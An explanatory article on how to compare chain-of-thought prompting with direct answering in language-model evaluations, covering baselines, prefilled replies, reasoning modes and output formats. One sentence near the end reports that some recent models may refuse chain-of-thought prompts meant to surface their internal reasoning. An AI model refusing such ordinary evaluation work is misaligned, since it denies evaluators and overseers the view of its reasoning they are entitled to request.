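# Comparing chain-of-thought prompting with direct answering: how to measure when step-by-step reasoning helps or harms

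## What is compared when chain-of-thought is measured against a direct answer?

In chain-of-thought prompting, the user asks a large language model to write out its reasoning before it gives an answer. Researchers introduced the technique in 2022, and it soon became standard for arithmetic, logic and other problems that take several steps. Written reasoning takes time and computing, so people who run these models want to know when it is worth using. To find out, they give a model the same questions twice, once with chain-of-thought prompting and once for a direct answer, with no written reasoning before it, and compare the scores.

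Chain-of-thought and direct-answer scores can differ because of factors that have little to do with reasoning, so the design of the comparison needs as much attention as its result.

### One problem, answered both ways

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the number 1854, which a model may produce as two tokens, 185 and 4. The user supplies a prompt, and the model writes its reply one token at a time, basing each token on the prompt and everything it has written so far. A zero-shot prompt contains only the question and perhaps an instruction, while a few-shot prompt puts a handful of solved examples before the question.

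*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) shows a model's replies to the same problem under two prompts. The model had to work out how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. Both prompts began with the same solved example, about a man with 5 tennis balls who buys two cans of 3. In one prompt, the example gave only the answer, 11. In the other, it first showed that two cans of 3 make 6 and that 5 plus 6 makes 11. With the answer-only example, the model incorrectly answered 27. With the worked example, it wrote that 23 minus 20 leaves 3 and that 3 plus 6 makes 9, and correctly answered 9.

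### From one problem to a gain

A single problem proves little, so researchers use a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. For every reply, a rule or small program finds the final answer and checks it against the known one. This step is answer extraction. Accuracy is the percentage of questions on which the extracted answer is right, and the gain is a difference between two accuracies, in percentage points:

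gain = accuracy with chain-of-thought − accuracy with a direct answer

A negative gain is a harm, but a positive gain can also include harms, because the gain is a net figure. A gain of 10 points on 100 questions could mean that written reasoning corrected ten wrong answers and spoiled no correct ones, or that it corrected thirty and spoiled twenty. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) includes an example of a spoiled answer, in which a model is asked where a well-used toy car is likely to be, with "child's room" and "house" among the options. Answering directly, the model correctly chose the child's room. Reasoning step by step, it wrote that a child's room is usually in a house and chose the house.

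The accuracy scores for chain-of-thought and direct answering both depend on the rule used to extract answers from the model's replies. If the rule finds no answer, the reply normally counts as wrong, even if the model had worked out the right answer. If it finds several, the rule also has to determine which one to use. Kojima and colleagues took the first number, so a reply of "probably 375 and 376" was recorded as 375.

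### The benchmarks that recur

Most of the evidence comes from a few benchmarks, which differ in what their questions require and in their answer space, the set of allowed answers.

GSM8K is a set of about 8,500 school arithmetic word problems, which people wrote for *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021). Each problem takes two to eight steps of adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing. In one, the solver is told how many sodas each guest drinks at a party with three 12-packs and must work out how many remain. The answer is always a number, so a lucky guess is unlikely.

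MATH-500 is a harder set of 500 problems from MATH, an older collection of 12,500 competition problems. It comes from *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023). The problems span seven subjects, from prealgebra to precalculus, and five levels of difficulty, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026). The answer is a number for 398 of them. The rest have other kinds of answers, such as algebraic expressions, and are harder to score automatically.

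MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, including law, medicine, history and mathematics, with four options per question. Many questions test recall of facts, though some need calculation. MMLU-Pro is a later version with harder questions and up to ten options, so random guessing scores around 10% instead of 25%. GPQA has graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four options. Specialists wrote them to be difficult even for clever non-specialists with a search engine.

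BIG-Bench Hard is a set of 27 logic and language tasks that earlier models had done badly on. In one, the model reads a list of movements and decides whether they lead back to the starting point. In 25 of the tasks, the answer is a letter, one of a pair of words such as yes or no, or a whole number; the other two allow free text. The tasks fall into several families, groups of problems that demand the same kind of work, so in an average over all 27, a gain in one family can hide a harm in another.

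### How the comparison began

The comparison between step-by-step solutions and direct answers slightly predates chain-of-thought prompting. In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues trained a model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on written solutions to GSM8K problems. It solved 20.6% of the test problems, compared with 5.2% when they trained it to output only the final answer.

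Wei and colleagues obtained a similar effect in 2022 without any training. They put eight example problems with written-out solutions in the prompt, and for the direct condition they used examples with only the answers. On GSM8K, Google's largest PaLM model, with 540 billion parameters, scored 17.9% with direct answers and 56.9% with chain-of-thought. The smallest PaLM, with 8 billion, fell from 4.9% to 4.1%. The team found that small models wrote fluent but illogical chains of thought. The largest PaLM scored 94.1% both ways on word problems that need only one operation, where there was little reasoning to write out and little room to improve.

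A few months later, Kojima and colleagues removed the examples. They added the sentence "Let's think step by step" after the question, and the model wrote out its reasoning. They then appended that reasoning and a cue such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is" to the prompt, and called the model again to get the number. With an OpenAI model of the GPT-3 family, this raised accuracy on GSM8K from 10.4% to 40.7%, and on MultiArith, an easier arithmetic set, from 17.7% to 78.7%. When they replaced the "step by step" sentence with one about a good restaurant nearby, accuracy on MultiArith was 17.5%. Eight worked examples still did better on GSM8K, at 48.7%.

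These papers already reported cases where chain-of-thought lowered accuracy. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice dataset, Kojima and colleagues measured 68.8% accuracy for direct answers and 64.6% with chain-of-thought.

### What differs besides the reasoning

Switching from a direct prompt to a chain-of-thought prompt changes the length and layout of the reply as well as the reasoning. A chain-of-thought reply is longer, often by a factor of ten or more, and its answer comes at the end rather than at or near the beginning. A length limit that a direct answer never reaches can therefore cut off a chain of thought before the answer appears. The extraction rule must also separate the answer from the many intermediate numbers in a chain of thought, whereas a direct reply may consist of one number.

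Answer format can affect the measured difference more than the reasoning does. Kojima and colleagues compared the two methods on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require the model to combine facts. With the cue "The answer (Yes or No) is", direct answers scored 12.7% and chain-of-thought 54.8%, a gain of 42.1 points. When the team removed the words in brackets, direct answers scored 54.3% and chain-of-thought 52.3%, a loss of 2.0 points. Guessing would score about 50%, so chain-of-thought was close to guessing under both cues. The 12.7% score is unlikely to reflect what the model knew. The most likely explanation is that many direct replies contained no yes or no for the answer-extraction rule to find.

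Some gains survive the same change of cue. In the Coin Flip puzzle, four people each turn a coin over or leave it, and the model must say whether the coin still shows heads. The gain on this task fell from 78.6 points to 34.0, so more than half of it depended on the cue, but the remaining effect is still large.

The last difference is the amount of computation. A model passes its input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token, which limits how many sequential steps it can carry out without writing anything. Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Opening the Black Box*, a survey of how models reason internally, that written steps extend this limit because the model can read an intermediate result back in and continue from it. Chain-of-thought therefore uses far more computation per question than a direct answer does. Sprague and colleagues argue that a fair comparison would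 give both conditions the same amount, for example by getting direct answers under several prompts and combining the results.

### Two questions with different answers

Whether any of these differences is a flaw depends on what the evaluator wants to know.

To choose which prompt to deploy in a product, a developer should run both exactly as the product would, with its extraction rule and length limit, so that the comparison includes the differences that would affect users. If chain-of-thought replies often come back in a format the product cannot read, users will get fewer right answers, and the comparison should count that loss. If the model reasons a little even when the prompt asks for the answer alone, the comparison should include that too, since the model will do the same for customers.

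A researcher may instead want to know the effect of written reasoning itself. The two conditions should then be alike in everything else, and the direct answer must contain no reasoning. Keeping reasoning out of the direct answer is hard because many current models write out their working even when instructed not to.

In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) found that the measured benefit of chain-of-thought for one model depended heavily on the baseline. They tested Qwen4-Max, a commercial model, after turning off its built-in reasoning mode, in which it has been trained to reason before every reply without being asked. On the 398 numeric problems of MATH-500, chain-of-thought gained 2.7 points over a requested baseline, in which the prompt asked for only the final answer. It gained 16.0 points over a forced baseline,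 in which the evaluators wrote the opening of the answer themselves and stopped the model a few words later. A team that would otherwise just ask for the answer can expect the smaller gain. The larger gain is a closer but still imperfect measure of what written reasoning contributes, since Ariel and colleagues caution that starting a reply and cutting it short can itself change how some models answer.

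### Which models gain most?

The distinction is relevant to a disagreement in the literature. Both 2022 prompting papers concluded that large models benefit most from chain-of-thought prompting. Wei and colleagues found that it began to help at around 100 billion parameters and hurt most models below 10 billion.

Later results link the benefit of chain-of-thought less clearly to model size. *A comparison of chain-of-thought reasoning strategies across datasets and models* (Hebenstreit et al., 2024) tested nine reasoning prompts on six models, scoring them from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect). GPT-4, the strongest model, rose from 0.71 to 0.83 with its best prompt. But Command-XL, a smaller and much weaker model, rose from 0.26 to 0.42, and the study found no strong link between size and benefit. The exact figures deserve some caution because there were only 198 questions per prompt and the best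 of the nine prompts was picked afterwards. *Prompting Science Report 2* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) reported that chain-of-thought mainly helps models that do not reason unprompted, which are often older or smaller.

Both claims could be true of the models they were based on, since small models in 2022 could not write a sensible chain of thought and many in 2025 could. But the baselines also differed. Wei and colleagues showed the model examples with bare answers, which discourages it from writing out its reasoning. When Ariel and colleagues put five such examples before GSM8K questions, the share of direct replies longer than 16 tokens fell from 43.7% to 4.0%. In the 2025 report, the baseline prompt either requested only the answer or gave the question with no instruction. A model that reasons anyway under those conditions already gets much of the benefit without chain-of-thought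 prompting, so its measured gain will be small even if it depends heavily on written reasoning.

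## How do you obtain a direct answer that contains no reasoning?

Most researchers rely on the prompt to get a direct answer. Ariel and colleagues reviewed 20 published comparisons and found only four that constrained the direct answer. The others asked for the final answer alone, showed examples with bare answers or posed the question with no instruction, and did not limit the length of the reply.

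If a model reasons even when asked for a direct answer, the measured gain from chain-of-thought is too small. Some models do this far more often than others, so the error also affects which models appear to benefit.

### Requested and forced answers

In a paper published in November 2026, Ariel and colleagues measured how much this matters. They tested 29 open-weight models from five families (Gemma, Llama, Mistral, Phi and Qwen), each with up to 35 billion parameters, and switched off any built-in reasoning mode. They then repeated the experiment with six larger models, the largest with 675 billion parameters, and with the commercial model Qwen4-Max.

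Each model answered questions from GSM8K, MATH-500 and BIG-Bench Hard under three conditions. All three prompts asked the model to put its final answer in a box, using a mathematical typesetting command, so that the answer was easy to find. The chain-of-thought prompt added "Let's think step by step". The requested baseline asked for the answer without any working. The forced baseline used the same prompt as the requested baseline, but the team prefilled the reply with the opening of the box and let the model add at most 16 tokens. That limit is long enough for every MATH-500 answer they used but too short for a worked solution.

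One problem is to find what number to multiply 10 by in order to divide it by 2/3. When told to give only the answer, one of the Qwen models wrote 84 tokens, including an explanation of reciprocals, and correctly answered 3/2. When its response was started for it with an open answer box, the same model wrote "10 × 3/2", which is wrong.

Small changes in a prompt's wording or layout can also shift accuracy. The team therefore ran every question in every condition with 24 templates, or versions of the prompt, and averaged the results. They set aside 24 more templates for later tests.

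### How often models reason anyway

To estimate how much reasoning gets into the requested baseline, the team measured w, the share of direct answers longer than 16 tokens, the limit in the forced baseline. On average, w was 43% on both GSM8K and MATH-500 and 32% on BIG-Bench Hard. On GSM8K it ranged from 0% for some models to 100% for others.

A long answer may not contain reasoning, so the team had another model, Claude Opus 5, read a sample of 2,525 requested answers. It found a step towards the answer, such as a calculation or deduction, in at most 1% of the short answers. Among the long ones, it found such a step in 68% on MATH-500, 63% on GSM8K and 44% on BIG-Bench Hard. Most of the other long answers only added text, for example by restating the question. So w is an upper estimate of how often a model reasons. Qwen4-Max gave long answers to 76% of the GSM8K questions, and this estimate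 was close to the truth, since all 80 of its long answers in the mathematics samples contained reasoning.

Models also reasoned more on harder questions. A question counted as hard for one model if the other models' forced answers to it were mostly wrong. On both mathematics benchmarks, each 10 points of difficulty raised the odds of a long answer by about 11%. The baseline therefore includes reasoning most often on the questions where reasoning is most likely to help.

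A firmer instruction reduces the reasoning in requested answers but does not eliminate it. On GSM8K, every requested answer was long when the prompt gave no instruction about working, and a third were still long when it told models not to show any working under any circumstances. Across six wordings of the request, requested accuracy rose and fell with the amount of reasoning, while forced accuracy stayed between 22.8% and 25.1%. Rewording one sentence of a requested baseline can therefore change the measured gain even when the model and task stay the same.

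### The order of the models changes

Which models gained most from chain-of-thought depended partly on the baseline. Ariel and colleagues compared the gains of every pair of models under both baselines. The order changed for 21% of pairs on MATH-500, 20% on GSM8K and 18% on BIG-Bench Hard.

Near-ties do not explain all of these reversals. On MATH-500, 314 pairs had gains more than 5 points apart under both baselines, and 50 of them still changed order. Changing only the template reversed 4 to 8% of pairs. The larger models also changed order in 9 of 45 comparisons, and their size did not predict how often they reasoned. On GSM8K, w was 41% for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, 27% for a related 8-billion-parameter model, and 0% for the largest Mistral model.

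The choice of baseline can even reverse the measured effect of a prompt. The team also tested five-shot prompting with answer-only examples. On GSM8K, the examples on average lowered accuracy by 5.67 points within the requested baseline and raised it by 2.87 points within the forced baseline. As the previous section described, such examples almost stop models from reasoning unprompted. Losing that reasoning outweighed any help from the examples in the requested baseline, but the forced baseline already prevented written reasoning.

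Researchers dispute which models benefit most from chain-of-thought prompting, and the choice of baseline affects the answer. On MATH-500, each extra point of baseline accuracy was associated with 0.03 points of extra gain under the requested baseline and 1.07 under the forced one. Requested baselines thus make stronger models appear to benefit less than they do. The choice of baseline had a less consistent effect on whether larger models gained more. Among eight series of models that differ mainly in size, the gain on MATH-500 rose with size in seven series under the requested baseline and four under the forced one. On BIG-Bench Hard, it rose in six under the requested baseline and all eight under the forced one.

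### Estimating one gain from the other

Because the two baselines differ mainly in how often the model reasons, w can be used to convert one gain into an estimate of the other. Let C be accuracy with chain-of-thought, F accuracy with forced answers and R accuracy with requested answers. Suppose that long requested answers are as accurate as chain-of-thought and short ones as accurate as forced answers. Requested accuracy is then a mixture of the two:

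R = w × C + (1 − w) × F

Subtracting both sides from C gives the gain over the requested baseline:

C − R = (1 − w) × (C − F)

Ariel and colleagues call the right-hand side the corrected gain. For Qwen4-Max on MATH-500, w was 0.79 and the gain over the forced baseline was 16.0 points. The formula predicts a gain of 0.21 × 16.0, or 3.4 points, over the requested baseline. They measured a gain of 2.7 points, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 3.9.

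The assumptions behind the formula hold only roughly. On MATH-500, long requested answers were correct 38.0% of the time, compared with 46.9% for chain-of-thought and 17.7% for forced answers to the same questions. They therefore captured about 70% of the benefit of chain-of-thought, where the formula assumes all of it. The correction can still put models in a better order, as these counts show:

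| Benchmark | Pairs in a different order under the two baselines | Pairs still in the wrong order after correction |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 84 of 406 | 24 |
| GSM8K | 83 of 406 | 48 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 68 of 378 | 70 |
| HotpotQA | 84 of 406 | 88 |

On BIG-Bench Hard the correction helped only when the scorer accepted correct answers in any format. On HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from several Wikipedia passages, it did not help at all.

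The main reason is that HotpotQA answers are often long names, which can exceed 16 tokens without any reasoning. The judge found reasoning in only 20% of the long answers. Raising the cutoff to 64 tokens did not solve this, because it missed 87% of the answers that contained reasoning. Chain-of-thought also had a median gain of only 0.7 points on HotpotQA, so small differences unrelated to reasoning could reverse the order of two models. Anyone applying the correction to a new benchmark should first read a sample of the long answers.

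### What an off switch leaves behind

Many newer models have a built-in reasoning mode that can be turned off, which seems like an easier way to get a direct answer. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works on three Qwen3 models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-Flash. They used yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, as well as open-ended questions from GSM8K and MATH.

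The team separated the final answer from the visible text before it and measured that text in three ways:

- The empty-thinking rate is the share of replies that contain an answer and nothing else.
- Question–pre-answer relevance is a score for how closely the text relates to the question. A separate model computes it by comparing numerical representations of the two.
- The explicit inference rate is the share of replies in which a judge model, GPT-5.5, found at least one step of reasoning.

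The explicit inference rate matters most for a direct-answer baseline, because a reply that restates the question breaks an answer-only instruction and scores high on relevance but contains no reasoning. On a sample of 600 replies, five human annotators agreed with the judge 98.8% of the time on average.

Lei and colleagues compared six prompt modes. One had the reasoning mode on and another had it off. The other four kept it off and added an instruction to think step by step, a request that allowed a short lead-in but no explanation, a strict request for the answer without any reasoning, or a prefilled reply that began "The answer is" and opened a box for the answer. For Gemini, the lowest available reasoning setting was "minimal", which may not be fully off.

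These are the shares of replies that still contained visible reasoning:

| Mode | Yes or no | Multiple choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning off | 5.2% | 45.6% | 99.7% |
| Reasoning off, strict request | 0.1% | 5.4% | 62.0% |

On open-ended questions, switching reasoning off moved almost all of the visible reasoning into the ordinary reply instead of removing it. Benchmark difficulty cannot fully explain this pattern, since the team found it again when they rewrote one set of questions for all three answer spaces.

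The effect of the strict request varied widely between models. On open-ended questions, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-235B still reasoned in about 98% and 99% of replies, and Qwen3-32B in 57%. For the three models from other developers, the pooled figures imply a rate below 20%. A model that ignores the instruction keeps the benefit of reasoning, so its baseline score is higher than if it had complied.

This can greatly affect the measured gain. The next table shows each Qwen3 model's average accuracy on GSM8K and MATH and its gain over two baselines.

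| Model | Chain-of-thought | Strict request | Prefilled reply | Gain over strict request | Gain over prefilled reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 79.4% | 79.8% | 18.6% | −0.4 | 60.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.4% | 55.3% | 33.6% | 28.1 | 49.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 85.3% | 85.2% | 40.7% | 0.1 | 44.6 |

Chain-of-thought helps only Qwen3-32B when compared with the strict request, but it greatly helps all three models, the smallest most, when compared with the prefilled replies. The prefilled runs used fewer questions for two of the models and differed in some technical settings, but these differences are unlikely to explain gaps of 45 to 60 points.

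### Does prefilling lower accuracy by itself?

Prefilling prevents the model from reasoning before its answer, but an opening that the model did not write might also confuse it. Yes-or-no questions can help check for this, because only about 5% of the replies to them contained visible reasoning with the reasoning mode off. If prefilling caused a large fall in accuracy on these questions, removing that small amount of reasoning could not explain it.

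Lei and colleagues measured such a fall. Across four models, average accuracy on yes-or-no questions was 83.9% with reasoning off and 74.7% with a prefilled reply. Their detailed results suggest that this 9-point gap has two causes other than prefilling itself.

The first is a formatting problem in one model. DeepSeek-V4-Flash lost about 27 points, and about 28% of its prefilled yes-or-no replies had no usable answer in the box. In one reply, it left the box empty and then wrote that the answer was no, because Hawaii is a state, not a territory. Only the boxed answer was scored, so the reply counted as wrong.

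The second cause is a change in the mix of questions. For Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B, 83% of the yes-or-no questions in the ordinary runs came from BoolQ, the easier of the two datasets, compared with 59% in the prefilled runs. When the ordinary scores are reweighted to match the prefilled mix, all three Qwen3 models lose less than half a point from prefilling. Prefilling therefore seems to have barely harmed these models on yes-or-no questions. It could still do harm elsewhere, and on open-ended questions this test cannot separate a side effect of prefilling from the loss of reasoning.

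Ariel and colleagues tested how prefilling affects math scores. They compared short requested answers, which almost never contain reasoning, with answers to the same questions forced by prefilling. In the median model, the requested answers scored 0.1 points lower on MATH-500 and 3.4 points lower on GSM8K, so prefilling, if anything, slightly helped.

Forcing a direct answer, rather than requesting one, raised accuracy a lot in a few models. When asked for a direct answer, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B wrote a long one for only 4% of MATH-500 questions, yet forcing the answer raised its accuracy from 36.2% to 50.7%. A larger related model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, gained 11 points on GSM8K in the same way. The cause is unclear, but written reasoning cannot explain the gains, because the forced answers had no room for any. An evaluator can look for such effects by comparing forced and requested answers on questions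 that the model answers briefly when asked. If accuracy differs by more than a few points, the forced baseline is measuring something besides the absence of reasoning.

The prefill also has to be the start of the model's own reply. When Lei and colleagues put the same text at the end of the user's message, the models began a fresh reply and behaved much as they did with no instruction. In this setup, Qwen3-32B scored 93.6% on GSM8K and never gave a bare answer.

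The length limit is necessary too. Lei and colleagues allowed prefilled replies to run for thousands of tokens, and in one reply Qwen3-235B did its arithmetic inside the box, writing "170 + 23 − 20 − 13 = 160". Other replies contained an answer, then reasoning, then a corrected answer. Nearly all of Qwen3-4B's prefilled replies to open-ended questions continued with reasoning after the box. Without a limit, an evaluator should score the first answer, as the team did, and check that the box contains no working.

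### Answer-only examples and empty reasoning blocks

When an evaluator cannot prefill the reply, the best alternative is to put answer-only examples in the prompt, which requires no special access to the model. On GSM8K, 4.0% of replies to requests for a direct answer were still long with five such examples, compared with 33% with the firmest instruction.

The drawback of using examples is that they also teach the model other things. On BIG-Bench Hard, Ariel and colleagues found that five examples raised accuracy by 21.7 points when the scorer accepted only the requested format, but by only 1.4 points when it accepted any format. Most of the apparent improvement therefore came from the model learning how to present the answer. To keep this effect out of the measured gain from chain-of-thought, the chain-of-thought prompt should contain the same example questions with worked solutions, as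 in the original 2022 experiments.

If a model reasons in a separate block before its reply, an evaluator with enough control can leave that block empty. In *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) used a version of this method on six open-weight reasoning models. They recorded a full chain of reasoning, cut it off at various points and had the model answer from what remained. For the no-reasoning condition, they removed every step.

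The evaluator can also use this method to measure the value of half the reasoning, or a tenth of it. But even with an empty reasoning block, the model can still write its working in the reply, as the models in *Thinking Inertia* did with their reasoning modes off. To prevent that, the evaluator also has to prefill the answer and limit its length.

### Which models still have an off switch?

These methods are all becoming harder to use on the strongest commercial models. Anthropic's developer guide *Thinking* lists the settings that each Claude model accepts, and OpenAI publishes similar guidance for its GPT models. Google Cloud states that users cannot turn reasoning off in the older Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro. Google's Japanese-language guide *Gemini が考えています* adds that users cannot fully turn it off in Gemini 3 Flash either, since the model probably will not reason at the "minimal" setting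 but may. Ariel and colleagues report that Google's current flagship also rejects requests to turn reasoning off.

Two companies that host other developers' models fill in part of the picture for those. T-Systems lists several that still accept a setting of "none", while Tinfoil names two that always reason. In late November 2026 the position was as follows:

| Developer | Reasoning always on | Reasoning can be switched off |
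|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Opus 5.5 | Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8; Haiku 5.5 and Opus 5 except at the two highest effort settings |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol, GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-5.5 |
| Others | Kimi K3.1 Pro, GLM-5.3 | Qwen4-Max, Qwen 3.8 27B, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Mistral Small 4 |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 falls between the two columns because it rejects the usual off setting but accepts another that stops it from reasoning before it replies.

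Prefilling is also disappearing. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 return an error if a developer tries to write the start of the reply. Qwen4-Max still let developers turn reasoning off or prefill the reply, so Ariel and colleagues could measure it under both baselines.

When a model's reasoning cannot be turned off, a short visible reply is no evidence that the model answered directly. The reasoning text of Claude models from the fifth generation on is hidden by default, and OpenAI's interface never shows the raw reasoning, so a one-word reply may follow thousands of hidden tokens. Evaluators can still detect this reasoning, because OpenAI reports the number of reasoning tokens with each reply, and a Claude reply includes a reasoning block even when its text is hidden.

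Treating only the replies that used no hidden reasoning as direct answers would select mostly easy questions, since Anthropic says that its models may skip reasoning on simple requests. It is fairer to run all the questions at both the lowest and highest effort settings. That comparison measures the value of more reasoning, but it doesn't show how the model would perform with none.

Anthropic warns that several recent Claude models may also refuse a chain-of-thought prompt meant to elicit their internal reasoning in the visible reply. Evaluators should count these refusals separately so that they aren't mistaken for wrong answers caused by chain-of-thought.

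### Choosing a baseline

A developer should measure the gain over the exact request that the product will use. A researcher studying written reasoning should use the forced baseline wherever the model allows it, and check for side effects on briefly answered questions. Both should report how they obtained the direct answers and the value of w for each model. Counting w doesn't require an answer key or a judge, and 50 questions were enough to estimate it well on mathematics.

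The choice of baseline matters most to someone ranking models. Ariel and colleagues imagined a team that can use chain-of-thought on only a third of its models and wants to pick those that gain most from it. If the team will ask its other models for bare answers but picks by gains over the forced baseline, the chosen models gain 8.8 points less on GSM8K and 13.1 points less on MATH-500 than if it had used the matching baseline. The opposite mistake reduces the gain by 2.4 to 3.0 points on the three main benchmarks.

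If only forced gains are available, multiplying each by 1 − w recovers most of the loss on mathematics. On MATH-500, this reduced the gap between the team's choice and the best possible choice from 13.2 points to 0.8.

The choice of baseline matters less for a team deciding whether to use chain-of-thought with a single model. Most models gained so much from chain-of-thought that either baseline would justify using it. When the rule was to use chain-of-thought if it gained a model more than 5 points, the two baselines led to different decisions for only 7 to 12% of models.

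A team that does not yet know how it will deploy its models can run a split pilot. In the version Ariel and colleagues tested, each model answers 100 questions with chain-of-thought, and also answers 50 of them under the requested baseline and the other 50 under the forced one. This takes no more calls than an ordinary pilot. The team then ranks the models by their average gain over all 100 questions. On GSM8K, the split pilot's choice was 1.83 points below the best possible choice under whichever deployment gave the larger gap, compared with 2.78 points for the better of the two single-baseline pilots. The split pilot also had the smaller worst-case loss on the other three benchmarks, including HotpotQA, where the correction with w had failed.

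## How does the requested output format change the measured gain?

Even when a direct answer contains no reasoning, the requested output format can distort the comparison by changing what the model writes. Software often needs replies in a fixed format such as JSON, which organizes text into named fields. A chain-of-thought reply might have a "reason" field for the working and an "answer" field for the result. If this format makes the model reason less, or reason only after it has answered, accuracy with chain-of-thought falls, and so does the measured gain. Better answer extraction cannot fix this, because the reply itself is worse.

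An evaluator can ask for a format in the prompt, though the model may ignore the request, or enforce it with constrained decoding, which blocks any token that would break the format. At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a probability. Constrained decoding sets the probability of the forbidden tokens to zero and scales up the rest. For example, if the answer field must hold a whole number, the model can write only digits there. Evaluators often use both methods at once, so a change in accuracy could come from either.

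### Losses on reasoning, gains on classification

In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) compared free-text replies with replies in JSON and two similar formats. They tested five models and averaged the results over several wordings of each prompt. The models were supposed to reason step by step in every format, so they measured how format affects chain-of-thought.

On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 76.0% in free text and 49.3% when the prompt asked for JSON with specified fields. Llama 3 8B fell from 75.1% to 48.9%, while Gemini 1.5 Flash stayed at about 89%. Claude 3 Haiku fell furthest, from 86.5% to 23.4%, but many of its JSON replies could not be parsed, so much of that fall may not reflect worse reasoning. When the prompt asked for JSON without specifying the fields, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 74.7%, so nearly all of its drop came from the instructions about what the JSON should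 contain.

Classification tasks often showed the opposite pattern. On DDXPlus, where a model picks a patient's diagnosis from 49 diseases, Gemini 1.5 Flash did much better in JSON mode, which makes the model produce valid JSON. Tam and colleagues suggest that the format helped by narrowing the possible answers.

### When the answer comes before the reasoning

One of the largest losses, on the Last Letter task, came from the order of the output fields. The task is to join the last letters of four names, so "Ian Peter Bernard Stephen" gives NRDN. Tam and colleagues found that every GPT-3.5 Turbo reply in JSON mode put the answer field before the reason field, so the model gave its answer before writing out any reasoning.

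A model writes from left to right, so reasoning that comes after an answer cannot affect it. If the output format puts the answer first, the reply is a direct answer with an explanation attached, even when the prompt asks for chain-of-thought. An evaluator who compared such replies with ordinary direct answers would measure a gain close to zero, even on a task where reasoning before the answer helps a lot.

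JSON mode does not control which fields appear or in what order. Tam and colleagues also tested GPT-4o mini with a stricter setting that enforces a list of fields. On Last Letter, the model scored 76.0% in JSON mode, 86.1% with the stricter setting and 83.1% in free text. On GSM8K, the scores were 87.0%, 91.7% and 94.6%. The stricter setting did better than JSON mode on both tasks, which is hard to explain if constraints themselves harm reasoning.

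Field order can also change without the evaluator noticing. *Let Me Structure Freely?*, a Khan Academy talk at PyData Global (2025), traced many problems with structured replies to the order of entries in Python dictionaries, which varies with how each software framework handles them. Checking the order in the saved replies is therefore safer than checking it in the code.

Some formats leave no room for reasoning. One is function calling, in which the model replies by filling in the inputs of a computer program. *Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) tested GPT-4o mini on 100 of the hardest problems from the MATH collection. The model solved 60% in free text but only 10% when it had to reply with a function call, because it filled in the inputs without reasoning first. When the call was optional, the model used it for only 8 problems and scored 57% overall.

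### The rebuttal

In November 2024, the company .txt published a blog post responding to the 2024 study. The company has a commercial interest in the question. It makes Outlines, a popular open-source library for constrained decoding, and advertises a service that enforces output formats (*Your schema is a contract. We enforce it*).

Kurt's response, *Say What You Mean*, points out that the free-text and JSON prompts differed in more than format. On Last Letter, the free-text prompt specified how to present the answer. The JSON-mode prompt for Llama 3 8B told the model to "use the tool" but did not mention JSON, name the tool or list any fields. In the original chart, the model scored below 10% with that prompt and about 70% in free text.

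Kurt reran three tasks with the same Llama model. For Last Letter, he wrote a prompt that named the fields, put the reasoning first and included a worked example with four names. Using this prompt, the model scored 77% with constrained decoding and 73% without it. Accuracy also rose slightly with constrained decoding on the other two tasks, from 77% to 78% on GSM8K and from 41% to 44% on Shuffled Objects, in which the model tracks items as people swap them.

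The rerun is good evidence that the original collapse on Last Letter came from the prompt, but weaker evidence for Kurt's broader claim that constrained decoding improves performance. He tested one small model, and a 4-point difference on the 150 Last Letter questions is only six answers. His constraint also allowed only answers of exactly four capital letters, which prevented some wrong answers.

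### What constrained decoding can and cannot do

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, show mathematically why a constraint on the final answer should do no harm. Suppose that the model has finished reasoning and is about to write its answer. Let P be the probability that it writes the correct answer without a constraint. At each token t of the correct answer, let Z<sub>t</sub> be the total probability of all the tokens that the format allows. Constrained decoding divides by Z<sub>t</sub> at each step, so for an answer of T tokens:

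probability with the constraint = P ÷ (Z<sub>1</sub> × Z<sub>2</sub> × … × Z<sub>T</sub>)

Each Z<sub>t</sub> is at most 1, so the probability of a correct answer stays the same or rises. For example, suppose the correct answer is the single token 9, which has a probability of 60%, and non-digit tokens have a total probability of 20%. Allowing only digits raises the probability of a correct answer to 0.60 ÷ 0.80, or 75%.

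The proof applies only when the format allows the correct answer and the reasoning is the same in both cases. It therefore does not cover a model that must reason inside a JSON field, because the constraint can change the reasoning too. Nguyen and colleagues accept that the effect could then be positive or negative.

They also tested constraints on the answer alone. Six Qwen models reasoned freely about Last Letter problems, and a second model then extracted each final answer. With the reasoning held fixed, constraining the extracted answer to the right format and to four letters raised accuracy by 2.8 to 5.8 points. Asking the second model for JSON instead of plain text, without constraining its output, raised accuracy by 2.7 to 6.6 points.

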